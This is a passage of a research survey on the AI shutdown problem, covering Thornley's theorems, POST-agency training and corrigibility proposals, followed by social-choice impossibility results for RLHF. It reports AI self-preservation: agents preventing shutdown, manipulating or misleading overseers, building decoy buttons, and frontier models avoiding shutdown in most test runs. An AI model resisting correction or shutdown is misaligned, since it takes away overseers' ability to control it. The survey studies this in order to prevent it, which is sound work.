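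To hit such a target, designers would have to know how well the agent could do if it carried on. *Utility indifference* describes a remedy by Stuart Armstrong, a correction that always makes shutting down exactly as good as carrying on. The page doesn't present the problem as solved. An agent indifferent to the button also has no reason to keep it working.

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson's *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) instead proposes agents whose final goal is to be shut down, and which do useful work as a means to that end. The second theorem suggests that such an agent might manipulate people into pressing the button, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this danger.

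### Thornley's three theorems

Soares and colleagues consider agents that maximise an expected score. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, covers a wider class, using conditions on an agent's preferences between lotteries. A lottery assigns a probability to each course of events that might follow an action. His first theorem has six conditions:

- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which others are available.
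- Backward Induction: the agent thinks at least one step ahead and judges an action by what it predicts will follow.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent doesn't care in itself whether it tried to interfere with the button.
- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: moving probability between lotteries that the agent finds equally good makes no difference to it.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
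- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.

The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed or try to get it pressed. These actions change only the probability that the button is pressed. According to the theorem, every agent that meets the six conditions reliably tries to prevent the press if it prefers to stay on, and to cause the press if it prefers to shut down. For example, if interfering raises the chance of staying on from 50% to 90%, an agent that prefers to stay on will interfere. Even the slightest preference is enough, because interfering has no downside for the agent in this setup.

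The second theorem shows that useful agents often have such a preference. It keeps Option Set Independence and Transitivity and adds Completeness, which requires the agent to rank any two lotteries or find them equally good. Suppose an agent can discover 0 to 5 facts before either an early or a late shutdown, and always prefers more facts when the timing is the same. There are 36 ways to pair an early outcome with a late one. If the agent finds 3 facts early as good as 2 late, it must prefer 3 late to 3 early. Each early outcome can therefore be as good as at most one late outcome, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the pairs.

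The third theorem covers cases where an agent must give something up to delay shutdown. Suppose a patient agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and that after discovering 50 today, it doesn't care whether it shuts down at once or after an idle day. It then prefers 101 facts tomorrow to 50 today followed by shutdown, so it would give up today's 50 facts to stay on for another day. More patient agents would give up more. The theorem assumes Completeness, Transitivity and Option Set Independence, and that the agent cares only about its success at each step and when it shuts down.

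Together, the theorems suggest that every agent that meets their conditions, and is discriminating and patient enough to be useful, will interfere in some situations (∀ agent ∃ situation). If safety means never interfering, this is a no-safe-system result for agents of that kind, and a builder who wants a safe agent has to find one that violates a condition. The theorems don't show how often such situations arise. The third theorem also covers only an agent's preferences, which the agent can act on only if it finds a way to interfere that requires no more sacrifice than it would accept.

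### Which condition to give up

For each condition, Thornley asks whether a useful agent could violate it and whether violating it would stop the agent from interfering with the shutdown button. On a first look, he finds no condition for which both answers are clearly yes.

| Condition given up | Thornley's assessment |
|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Armstrong's correction does this. It shows some promise but has known faults. |
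| Backward Induction | An agent that doesn't think one step ahead is unlikely to be useful. |
| Better Chances | Sensible action under uncertainty seems to require it. |
| Transitivity, or indifference to shifted probabilities | Training might achieve this, but it isn't clear how it would help. |
| Indifference to attempted manipulation | An aversion to interfering might be too narrow or too weak. |
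| Patience | Less patient agents will pay less to interfere, but they are also less useful. |
| Completeness | He was still exploring this option. |

The most natural idea is to train the agent to be averse to interference, but an agent that has learned not to block its shutdown button might still mislead the people who would press it, build a decoy button or enlist another agent. Developers could train against each trick they think of, but Thornley argues that nobody understands AI systems well enough to tell a general aversion from a collection of aversions to particular tricks. Nobody can measure whether the aversion would hold if the agent saw an unusually good opportunity to interfere.

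### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Thornley later proposed giving up Completeness. His condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), requires an agent to have many preferences between courses of events that end at the same time, and none between those that end at different times. The fact-finding agent would still prefer 5 facts to 4 if both came before an early shutdown, but it would have no preference in any of the 36 mixed pairs. Preference is defined here by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random.

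Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* that all the theorems about shutdown assume complete preferences. Thornley's first theorem doesn't, but it predicts interference only where the agent has a preference about the button, and POST removes that preference. POST also blocks the example with 50 and 101 facts, because the agent would neither prefer one of stopping at once and stopping a day later nor be indifferent between them. If it were indifferent, any improvement to one option would make it prefer that option, but an agent that lacks a preference without being indifferent may still have no preference after a slight improvement.

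Real actions usually change the probabilities of stopping at various times. In Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, a proof shows that POST and some further conditions imply a rule for such cases, Neutrality+. The agent works out how well each action does for each possible stopping time, adds up these values and ignores how likely each time is. The rule compares only actions that leave the same stopping times possible. Here is an example with invented numbers, where the value is the number of facts discovered:

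| | Facts if it stops early | Facts if it stops late | Chance of stopping late | Expected facts | Sum under Neutrality+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 20 | 50% | 15 | 30 |
| Obstruct it | 9 | 19 | 90% | 18 | 28 |

An agent that maximises the expected number of facts it discovers will obstruct the button. A neutral agent behaves as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it stops, so it leaves the button alone if obstructing it would mean discovering fewer facts by then. But it would obstruct the button if doing so helped it discover more facts no matter when it stopped.

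### Training agents to be neutral

The experiments use a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing the same length of run. The agent repeats a task in a series of rounds that look identical, and cannot remember its earlier choices. In round i, its reward is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of available lengths, c is the value it collects and m is the most it could collect in a run of that length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has chosen the long run twice gets 0.9 times the basic reward for a third long run, but about 1.11 times for a short one. Since it can't remember what it chose, it does best by choosing a length at random and then collecting as much as possible. Thornley and four co-authors proved that every policy that maximises this reward does both perfectly.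 In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, they showed that simple agents in small grid puzzles learn to do so.

Cullen and colleagues trained neural-network agents on 976 grids where an agent collects coins and can press a button to delay shutdown. On 200 new grids, these agents collected about 74% of the coins available before the shutdown time they chose, compared with 64–67% for agents trained in the ordinary way. Their choice of shutdown time scored about 0.75 for randomness, where 1 is a fair coin toss, while the ordinarily trained agents scored 0.

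They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, and tested whether it would influence a human overseer to gain time. After training, the share of cases in which it chose to do so fell from 91% to 47%. This is limited evidence of neutrality, because a model choosing between the two options at random would influence the overseer about 50% of the time. A neutral agent should almost never choose that option, since it had a lower payoff for any given length of time.

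A later account of the project, also called *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports a better test. Two larger models were trained on 2,048 prompts that offered good and bad runs of two lengths. They were then tested on 500 new prompts in which the model could make a late shutdown more likely by accepting a lower score for each run length. Doing so always raised the expected score.

| Model | Average probability of interfering, before and after | Share of prompts where interfering was the likeliest choice, before and after |
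|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62%, 30% | 59%, 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42%, 23% | 53%, 0% |

Both models fell below 50% by more than random choice would explain, although the theory predicts zero. Control prompts showed that the models had learned different things. Qwen was willing to interfere when doing so improved the score for each length, as a neutral agent should be, but Llama was reluctant even then. Llama may have learned something closer to a dislike of influencing shutdown, the kind of aversion Thornley doubted anyone could verify.

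POST alone doesn't stop an agent from creating other agents that resist shutdown. In a reply to a comment on the later account, one of its authors concedes this but expects such attempts to be easy to notice, because a neutral agent wouldn't give up anything to hide them. Such an agent would also find it much easier to make an exact copy of itself, which would be neutral too, than to make a capable agent with different preferences.

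### Whether incomplete preferences are acceptable

Someone might exploit an agent with incomplete preferences. Suppose the agent has secured 5 facts with an early shutdown. It has no preference between this and 3 facts with a late shutdown, so it may accept a swap. In the same way, it may then swap again for 4 facts with an early shutdown, which is worse than what it started with. Defenders reply that an agent can avoid such losses by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down, a rule that would make this agent refuse the second swap.

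The rule in that reply protects the agent by making it less neutral about when it stops. After the first swap, the agent always keeps the late shutdown when someone offers the early one, which is a preference by the behavioural definition. The language-model experiments tested single choices, so they don't show how trained models would handle a series of offers. It is also unknown whether an agent that can modify itself would keep the gaps in its preferences or fill them to avoid losses.

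Giving up Completeness resembles weakening Arrow's requirement that a rule produce a ranking. Weakening that requirement mostly led to unattractive rules, such as Gibbard's oligarchies and rules that leave every contested issue undecided. These rules fail to give an answer exactly where people need one. The equivalent here would be an agent with no preferences at all, which POST excludes by requiring many preferences between outcomes of the same length. The preferences it leaves out are between outcomes of different lengths, where designers want the agent to have none.

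Sometimes, though, an agent ought to care how long it runs. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls the loss from not caring a "safety tax". If a short run yields at most 1 coin and a long run 100, an agent that chooses between them at random collects 50.5 on average, while an ordinary agent collects 100. Both get the maximum score on the experiments' measure of usefulness, because it compares each run only with others of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't usefulness in the ordinary sense. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense, much as people can plan sensibly while believing that they can't change when they will die. This is plausible for a job whose length somebody else decides, but less so for a cleaning robot that has to detour to recharge, if a flat battery counts as shutdown.

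### Agents that are uncertain about their goal

Another way out keeps complete preferences but makes the agent unsure what people want. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that its planned action is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −8. Acting is then worth 2.8 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6 on average if the human knows the true value and decides correctly, because the human will stop the action whenever it is harmful. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone.

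The robot has less reason to wait for the human's decision as the human becomes less reliable. In the example, waiting is better than acting only if the human is wrong less than about 35% of the time. If the robot is certain its action is worth +10, it gains nothing by waiting, and any chance of human error makes waiting worse than acting.

The robot's list of possible goals also has to include the right one, or something close to it. In 2018 Ryan Carey constructed cases in which a programmer's mistake removes the robot's incentive to obey. Suppose the robot considers only goals under which its action is worth +10 or +2, when in fact it is worth −8. The robot will then treat a command to stop as a human error and carry on. Soares and colleagues had similarly objected that an AI unsure what gives people the most internal satisfaction might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better,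 and resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

Thorstad objects to Thornley's first theorem on the grounds that an agent can learn from a shutdown request. An urgent request is evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic, so an agent that cares about the outcome may come to prefer shutdown. This is consistent with the theorem, which would then predict that the agent tries to cause its own shutdown. An agent that cares about people's wishes might also dislike ignoring a request, and so violate the condition about attempted manipulation. Both responses assume that the agent cares about the right things to some degree, but Thornley wanted a safeguard for cases where training has failed to ensure that. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of always doing what people want and still be unwilling to cause a catastrophe after a clear warning. Neither Thorstad nor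 Thornley proves their premise about what training produces.

Experiments on existing models give limited support to both sides. Thorstad describes one in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88–95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that compliance took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. In another team's follow-up, three models stopped resisting when they were told how to let the shutdown happen. Unclear instructions therefore account for at least some of the resistance. No catastrophe was at stake in these tests, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

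### Putting obedience first

A designer could also rank several objectives so that no gain on a lower one makes up for a loss on a higher one. The term "non-Archimedean utilities" in the title of *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) refers to such rankings. The paper treats the shutdown problem as a game in which an AI tries to satisfy preferences that a human signals to it.

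*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes five objectives in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. It starts from a theorem that no single reward can make an agent corrigible in every environment of a certain kind. But the theorem assumes the reward is positive even in catastrophes, so it doesn't cover rewards that penalise them. The paper's own solution also combines the five objectives into a single score, with weights chosen to imitate a strict ranking. For example, if the task is worth between −10 and 10 and has weight 1, waiting could have weight 60. The agent would then score 60 for waiting and −60 for acting without approval, a difference of 120, while the task can change the score by at most 20.

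Nayebi proves that in a single round, the best policy for this agent is always to wait for approval, tell the truth and preserve the switch. Since the score rewards these things directly, the theorem mainly shows that the weights are large enough. The resulting agent can do anything a human approves, so it isn't degenerate, but somebody has to review every action. Nayebi also proves that corrigibility doesn't ensure a good outcome. Ensuring one requires a vigilant human who stops any action they expect to be harmful.

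The extension to many rounds is much weaker than it appears. It assumes that the smallest safety margin exceeds 2γ/(1 − γ) times the highest possible score in one round, where γ is the discount factor, the present value of one unit of reward in the next round. The margin is always less than a quarter of that score, so γ must be below 1/9. The theorem therefore covers only extremely impatient agents, which Thornley's third theorem suggests are of little use. If γ is 0.1, the bound on the probability of failure over ten rounds also multiplies the agent's errors by more than a billion. The guarantee of a net benefit to humans requires every safe step to achieve the maximum task value, and even then it allows no error.

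Nayebi also considers agents whose objectives an attacker has altered. No procedure can decide, for every such agent and environment, whether the agent will ever stop being corrigible. The proof is essentially the containment argument of Alfonseca and colleagues, so this is another no-general-method result. As a way out, Nayebi limits the check to a fixed number of steps and claims that a fast randomised procedure can then decide whether the probability of a violation is exactly zero. That claim is unlikely to be true in general. An agent could guess a random solution to a logic puzzle and misbehave only if the guess is right, so a fast check would also be a fast way to solve hard puzzles, as would a fast verifier for neural networks. Repeated test runs can still show that violations within the chosen number of steps are rare.

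## Claims that an AI cannot follow the values of many people

Even an AI system that reliably pursued its objective and accepted correction would have to serve people who want different things. Several papers use impossibility theorems about collective choice to argue that no system can follow everyone's values. Most concern reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models. In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, developers fit a reward model whose scores match those comparisons as closely as possible, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Fitting the reward model turns many people's preferences into one ranking, which is the task Arrow studied.

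### Arrow's theorem and human feedback

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, concludes from Arrow's theorem that there is no unique voting rule for training an AI through RLHF that treats all raters equally. But the theorem proves that no rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, which is not a claim about uniqueness. Relaxing one condition often leaves many rules, including some that treat everyone equally.

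In Mishra's example, 30% of raters rank three responses 1, 2, 3, 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. If only first choices count, response 2 wins. If response 3 is eliminated and its supporters' votes go to their second choice, response 1 wins with 55%. (Mishra swaps these two results.) Two developers with the same data could therefore train different systems by using different voting rules. That is a good reason for developers to publish their rules, as Mishra proposes, but it doesn't make a fair rule impossible.

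Whether the theorem limits RLHF depends on which of its conditions RLHF meets.

| Arrow's condition | Does RLHF meet it? |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Unclear. Mishra's list of axioms omits it, and raters may hold only some of the possible combinations of rankings. |
| Social ordering | The reward model does, because it gives each response a number. The language model need not, because it picks responses at random. |
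| Weak Pareto | Only for some reward models |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | No |
| Non-dictatorship | Yes, if developers pool the comparisons without regard to who made them |

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) describes a result by Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues. If the reward model can give each response any score, standard RLHF ranks responses as Borda's rule does. Borda's rule violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem, so standard RLHF already uses one of the classical ways out of the theorem.

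Mishra also recommends building systems for narrow groups of users instead of for everyone. Arrow's theorem applies even to two people choosing among three options, so narrowing the group helps only if its members' preferences share some structure.

### Private preferences

Mishra's second argument uses Sen's theorem that unanimity can conflict with giving two people the final say over their own private matters. Mishra infers that any AI built with RLHF "will be misaligned with every user in some dimension". But Sen's theorem implies only that every rule fails for some combination of preferences (∀ rule ∃ profile), and actual users may not have those preferences.

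Mishra's illustration contains no conflict. An AI can say that a political party is fascist (output 1), that it isn't (output 2), or that the matter is complicated (output 3). Rater A ranks these 3, 1, 2 from best to worst, and rater B ranks them 2, 3, 1. According to Mishra, respecting each rater's private choice puts 3 above 1 and 2 above 3. The raters share only the preference for 3 over 1, so output 2 satisfies every requirement. If B's ranking were 1, 2, 3, as in Sen's original example, both raters would prefer 1 to 2, which would complete a cycle of 3 above 1, 1 above 2 and 2 above 3.

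A chatbot can also answer different people differently. If people care only about the answers they get, it can give each of them what they prefer without violating liberty or unanimity. The conflict can return when people also care what the chatbot tells others, as they are likely to for political claims and less likely to for tone or length.

### Populations that no ranking can order

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, thinks Arrow's theorem may not bind AI systems, because it depends on treating people's preferences as incomparable and on the need to discourage dishonest votes. The first reason is sound, but discouraging dishonest votes is not one of Arrow's conditions. Eckersley is more worried about population ethics, the question of how good it would be for different numbers of people to exist at different levels of welfare.

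Start with 10 people at a welfare level of 100. Four principles, each of which many people find plausible, then lead to a cycle:

1. Raising those 10 people to 101 and adding 9,990 people with lives just worth living, at level 1, doesn't make things worse.
2. It would be at least as good for all 10,000 people to be equal at level 2.
3. It would be better still if all of them were at level 3.
4. The original 10 very happy people are at least as good as any number of people at a level as low as 3.

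No person or AI can rank all of these populations without breaking at least one of the four principles, so training a system on human judgments doesn't help if it still produces a complete ranking. Eckersley suggests letting the system leave some comparisons open, and proves that it must leave at least two open in any such cycle, because if only one were open, the others would settle it by transitivity. Alternatively, the system could spread its confidence over several rankings. Each ranking breaks at least one principle, so in a cycle of n steps some principle must have at least a 1/n chance of being broken, which is 25% here.

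These ways out are consistent, but they don't tell the system what to do. Eckersley's suggestions include asking a human, doing nothing and choosing at random. The theorem also doesn't show that these ways out are better than rejecting one of the principles, and some philosophers do reject the fourth. Eckersley argues that building such a contested view into a high-stakes system would be irresponsible, which is a judgment about politics and risk. A system that only compares outcomes for the same people avoids this particular cycle. Eckersley replies that systems for allocating medical resources already affect how long people live and how many children they have.

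### Reversing a unanimous preference

RLHF can also reverse a preference that every rater shares, which most voting rules can't do. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves this for reward models that score a response by a weighted sum of its features. The paper assumes that each rater ranks responses by such a sum too, with the rater's own weights. For every loss function (the measure of misfit that training minimises) in a broad class that includes the standard one, there are some responses and raters for which the best-fitting reward model reverses a unanimous preference (∀ loss function ∃ case).

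In a smaller example with invented numbers, three raters score responses on warmth and detail. Two of them use the score warmth + 3 × detail. The third dislikes both features and uses −3 × warmth − detail. Response P has 0 for both features. Q is one unit warmer than P, R is one unit more detailed than P, and S is 0.02 units less warm and 0.01 units more detailed than P. All three raters compare Q, R and S with P.

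| Compared with P | Score from each of the first two raters | Score from the third rater | Score from the fitted reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | +1 | −3 | +0.65 |
| R | +3 | −1 | +0.72 |
| S | +0.01 | +0.05 | −0.006 |

Everyone prefers S to P, but the reward model scores P higher. Two-thirds of the raters prefer Q to P and two-thirds prefer R to P, so the model fits these two comparisons best with a weight of about 0.7 on each feature. S is so similar to P that ranking the two wrongly barely worsens the fit. If S differed from P ten times as much in each feature, the reward model would rank them correctly.

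This example uses only three comparisons per rater, but the theorem holds even when developers know every rater's full ranking. The proof, like the example, relies on nearly identical responses, so the reversal may not do much harm. However, it violates a condition that every standard voting method satisfies.

Voting methods can respect every unanimous preference because they may return any ranking, whereas a linear reward model can produce only some rankings. Because of this limit, every rule that considers only which side has the majority in each pair also fails to guarantee this. When the model can't produce the majority ranking, the rule has to reverse some majority, and it may reverse a unanimous one because it treats majorities of 51% and 100% the same.

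Ge and colleagues also give a way out, a rule that considers only rankings that a linear model can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. At least one such ranking always exists because each rater's own ranking qualifies. The rule fills the places from the top, each time choosing, from the responses that can go there, the one that wins the most pairwise majority votes. It runs in polynomial time and returns the majority ranking whenever a linear model can produce it. But it works on a fixed list of responses, and a language model can write far more responses than anyone could list.

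### Larger reward models and better data

Real reward models are much more flexible than a weighted sum of two features. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) ask whether that flexibility restores unanimity. They treat each principle a developer wants a model to follow, such as helpfulness or honesty, as a voter. A reversal then occurs when one response is better than another by every principle but gets a lower score.

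Reversals can still happen when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. The proof for degree d uses d(d+1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. The same is true of neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given a suitable limit on the size of the weights. The construction needs 27 responses for width 2 and 1,683 for width 10. The result is conjectured, but not proved, to extend to deeper networks and to transformers of fixed size, which would cover the reward models that developers use.

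For every polynomial degree, there is a dataset that causes a reversal (∀ degree ∃ dataset), but no single dataset does so for every degree. If raters have compared every pair in a finite set of responses, a polynomial of high enough degree can give each response any score, and standard training then respects unanimity on that set. It isn't guaranteed to respect unanimity on responses outside the set.

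The failure can occur even without disagreement between raters. Hollender and Kraiczy show that a reward model can reverse a single person's preference if training limits the size of the model's weights. Training then fits large or frequent differences by giving up accuracy on small or rare ones. Disagreement has a similar effect to the limit, because large weights would fit the dissenting raters badly.

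Changing the data works better, at least in theory. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward model respects every unanimous preference, including those about responses nobody compared, if the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. Because of this symmetry, turning the model's weights towards a rater's own weights always improves the fit to that rater. If the model reversed a unanimous preference, its weights could be turned towards every rater's at once, so the model would not yet be the best fit.

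Both conditions matter. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling, which would fix the example with P and S. But the reversal would return if comparisons of Q and R with P then became 100 times as common as those of S with P. The theorem also assumes a continuous spread of comparisons, and nobody has worked out how many real comparisons would be enough. Even with ideal data, the model can disagree with a majority ranking. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it should always agree, since a shift in support from 49% to 51% would then reverse the whole result.

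### Which classical ways out carry over

| Classical way out | What happens with a reward model |
|---|---|
| Weaken independence, as Borda's rule does | It works if the model can give each response any score. With a more limited model, standard training may violate unanimity as well. |
| Restrict people's preferences | Linear preferences allow more rules that reward honesty. But if the reward model must be linear too, every rule based only on majorities violates unanimity in some cases. |
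| Accept less than a ranking | Choosing responses at random works if the language model can learn any set of probabilities. It is unknown how much of the benefit a more limited model keeps. |
| Use the strength of preferences | It works if developers can compare strengths between people. |
| Drop weak Pareto | Standard training sometimes does this by accident, and nobody gains from it. |

### Choosing responses at random

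A language model can give different answers to the same question, so it doesn't need a single best response. *Jackpot!* proposes training it to imitate a maximal lottery, which gives each response a probability such that people would prefer a response drawn from the lottery to one drawn in any other way at least as often as the reverse. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) explains that such a lottery exists even when majority preferences form a cycle, and that linear programming finds it efficiently.

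Mishra's three responses form a cycle. Response 1 beats response 2 by 10 percentage points, 2 beats 3 by 50 points, and 3 beats 1 by 40 points. The maximal lottery picks them with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, respectively. Against response 1, for example, the lottery has a 40% chance of picking response 2, which loses by 10 points, and a 10% chance of picking response 3, which wins by 40 points, so it ties with response 1 on average. It also ties on average with responses 2 and 3.

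*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) shows that, under certain assumptions about how people compare lotteries, only one rule satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions and treats people equally. This rule does not produce a ranking, because the majorities between single responses still form a cycle, but it does produce a best lottery, called a maximal lottery.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback, an existing training method, produces a maximal lottery if people choose at random when they are indifferent. They tested a related method on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, with simulated preferences about colours. Two people out of five ranked red first, green second and blue last, and the other three ranked blue first, red second and green last. The model answered "red" almost every time after RLHF, but "blue" after training with the lottery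 method. When green was not an option, both methods favoured blue. When the preferences formed a cycle, the model gave each colour about a third of the time after training with the lottery method, but gave one arbitrary colour after RLHF.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues count "blue" as the right answer because a majority prefers it. But two of the five people like blue least and nobody likes red least, so Borda's choice of red is a defensible compromise. A maximal lottery protects minorities only when there is no overall majority winner. Few people would mind if the lottery made a chatbot's favourite colour vary, but patients with the same symptoms should not get different advice by chance.

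The proof also assumes that the language model can assign any combination of probabilities to all responses up to some length. A real model can represent only some of these combinations, much as a linear reward model can produce only some rankings. The experiments had only three possible answers, so they don't show how much this limit matters.

### Measuring the effects on each person

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) starts from the consequences of a model's choices instead of its ranking. It assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features. For each choice between two responses, it multiplies the difference in their features by how much the model's chance of picking the first response exceeds 50%. The model's impact is the average of these products over all the choices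 it faces in use. For example, a model that usually picks the warmer response has a positive impact on warmth.

Each person's gain or loss from the model is calculated by applying their own weights to the model's impact. Total welfare is also linear in the impact, and the possible impacts form a convex set, so the model that maximises total welfare is easy to find. A training method implicitly amounts to a voting rule. If the choices the model faces in use resemble those in training, ordinary RLHF has the same impact as asking one randomly chosen rater to make each choice.

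This result is compatible with the reversed preference because the impact is an average. In the example, the fitted model picks Q over P 65.7% of the time, R over P 67.2% and S over P only 49.9%. A random rater would pick them over P 66.7%, 66.7% and 100% of the time. The small deviations on Q and R exactly cancel the large one on S because S differs so little from P. Wojtowicz and colleagues call RLHF "unanimous" when raters choose without errors, but their definition covers only cases where all raters have identical preferences.

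If raters' choices contain no errors, nobody can gain on average by misreporting them under RLHF. Letting a random person decide is a classical way to encourage honesty, and on richer sets of preferences it is the only one that also respects unanimity. Restricting preferences to linear ones makes other methods available, such as settling each choice by its own vote. Letting a random person decide can do far more harm than good. Suppose an action gives 99 people a benefit of 0.1 each and harms one person by 100. A random person would choose it 99% of the time, although its total benefit is only 9.9. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the welfare loss from this method has no upper limit in the worst case, but they found only limited losses in four real datasets, including one on kidney allocation.

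Another option is to set a floor below which no person's welfare may fall. In data from 2,387 people who compared responses from language models, some people were worse off under RLHF than under a model that tosses coins, and the same was true of the model with the highest total welfare. A floor at the coin-toss level prevents this but lowers average welfare somewhat. It is always achievable because the coin-tossing model meets it.

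All of this requires comparing utilities between people, as Sen's way out of Arrow's theorem does. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimate each person's weights from how consistently they choose, so a careless rater seems to have weaker preferences than a careful one and counts for less in the total. We can't tell from ratings alone whether that is fair.

### Learning from a sample

Arrow's rules use everyone's preferences about every option, but developers have answers from only a few people to a few questions. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) studies rules that use only a random sample of people and questions. For yes-or-no questions, a simple rule is to choose the policy that agrees with the most sampled answers, out of those the model could adopt. With enough answers, the chosen policy's agreement with the whole population is almost certainly close to the best possible. The number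 of answers needed grows with how flexible the model is, not with how large the population is, and halving the permitted error requires about four times as many.

The sample has to be random, and developers rarely hire raters that way. Mishra notes that about half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals. The guarantee also covers only average agreement. If the questions are comparisons between responses, Qiu's rule picks the available ranking with the fewest disagreements. Ge and colleagues show that this can still reverse a unanimous preference. Qiu's unanimity condition is weaker because it forbids a reversal only when the model could correct that one comparison without changing any other.

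Arrow's impossibility applies again when a question has three or more possible answers and the model can adopt any combination of rankings. Qiu proves that no rule based on samples can then satisfy versions of unanimity and independence and also settle on an order for every pair of answers on which the population isn't evenly split. A maximal lottery avoids this theorem because it doesn't settle on an order when there is a cycle.

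Qiu then restricts what the model can do. One answer is "privileged" over another if moving it above the other never takes the model outside its permitted policies. For example, suppose a fairness rule forbids punishing a small theft more harshly than a large one. Recommending a lighter punishment for the small theft is then always permitted, but recommending a harsher one may not be. If privileges run in a circle through at least three answers, the impossibility holds. The model can then put those answers in any order without changing anything else. This resembles a free triple in Arrow's theorem, except that there the voters have this freedom.

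Qiu describes this condition as both sufficient and necessary, but the necessity result is weaker. For every pattern of privileges without such a circle, Qiu constructs some set of permitted policies for which a rule exists (∀ pattern ∃ set). We don't yet know whether a rule exists for every set of policies with that pattern, so the absence of a circle doesn't guarantee a rule for a particular model.

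## Finding which assumptions matter and how often the bad case occurs

Listing the ways out of a theorem doesn't show whether the theorem needs all of its conditions or how often the bad cases occur. Social choice theorists have tools for answering both questions, and some of these tools also work on claims about AI.

### Minimal sets of conditions

A set of conditions is inconsistent if nothing can meet all of them. An inconsistent set is minimal if dropping any one condition leaves a set that something can meet. Arrow's five conditions are minimal because, for each one, some rule meets the other four. Majority voting fails only social ordering, Borda's rule fails only independence, a dictatorship fails only non-dictatorship, and a fixed alphabetical ranking fails only weak Pareto. Majority voting on single-peaked preferences fails only unrestricted domain. Even a useless rule counts, because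 it only has to show that the impossibility can't be proved without the condition it fails.

A minimal set of assumptions can still include some that are stronger than necessary. Arrow's unrestricted domain is an example, since a chain of free triples connecting the options is enough to prove the impossibility.

### Reducing Arrow's theorem to 36 profiles

*Computer-aided proofs of Arrow's and other impossibility theorems* (Tang and Lin, 2009) proves Arrow's theorem by reducing it to its smallest case, two voters and three options. If some rule met Arrow's conditions with more voters or options, another rule would meet them in the smallest case. To remove a voter, Tang and Lin make two voters always vote alike. To remove an option, they put it at the bottom of every voter's ranking and delete it from the result. The hard part is proving that the voters or option can be chosen so that the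 resulting rule has no dictator.

Without ties, two voters can rank three options in 36 ways. A voting rule assigns one of six rankings to each of these combinations, so there are 6^36 rules, or about 10^28. Independence leaves far fewer to check, because the comparison of A with B can depend only on which of the two each voter prefers. That gives four possible inputs, so there are 16 ways to settle each pair and 16^3, or 4,096, ways to settle all three. Unanimity fixes the answer for two of the four inputs, which leaves four ways to settle each pair and 64 ways to settle all three. Tang and Lin's search program took less than a second to find that only two rules, the two dictatorships, meet both conditions and always produce a ranking.

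They confirmed this with a SAT solver, a program that takes a list of logical statements and either finds a way to make them all true or establishes that there is none. They also listed the rules that satisfy independence and always produce a ranking, whether or not they respect unanimity. There are only 94:

| Kind of rule | Number |
|---|---|
| One voter dictates | 2 |
| The result is always the reverse of one voter's ranking | 2 |
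| The result never changes | 6 |
| One option is always first or always last, and the voters affect only the order of the other two | 84 |

Arrow's theorem therefore depends mainly on the independence assumption. Tang and Lin then proved a similar result for any number of voters. *Automated Reasoning in Social Choice Theory*, a 2014 review of computer-aided proofs, describes new results of this kind as more interesting than new proofs of old theorems.

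### Searching for impossibilities

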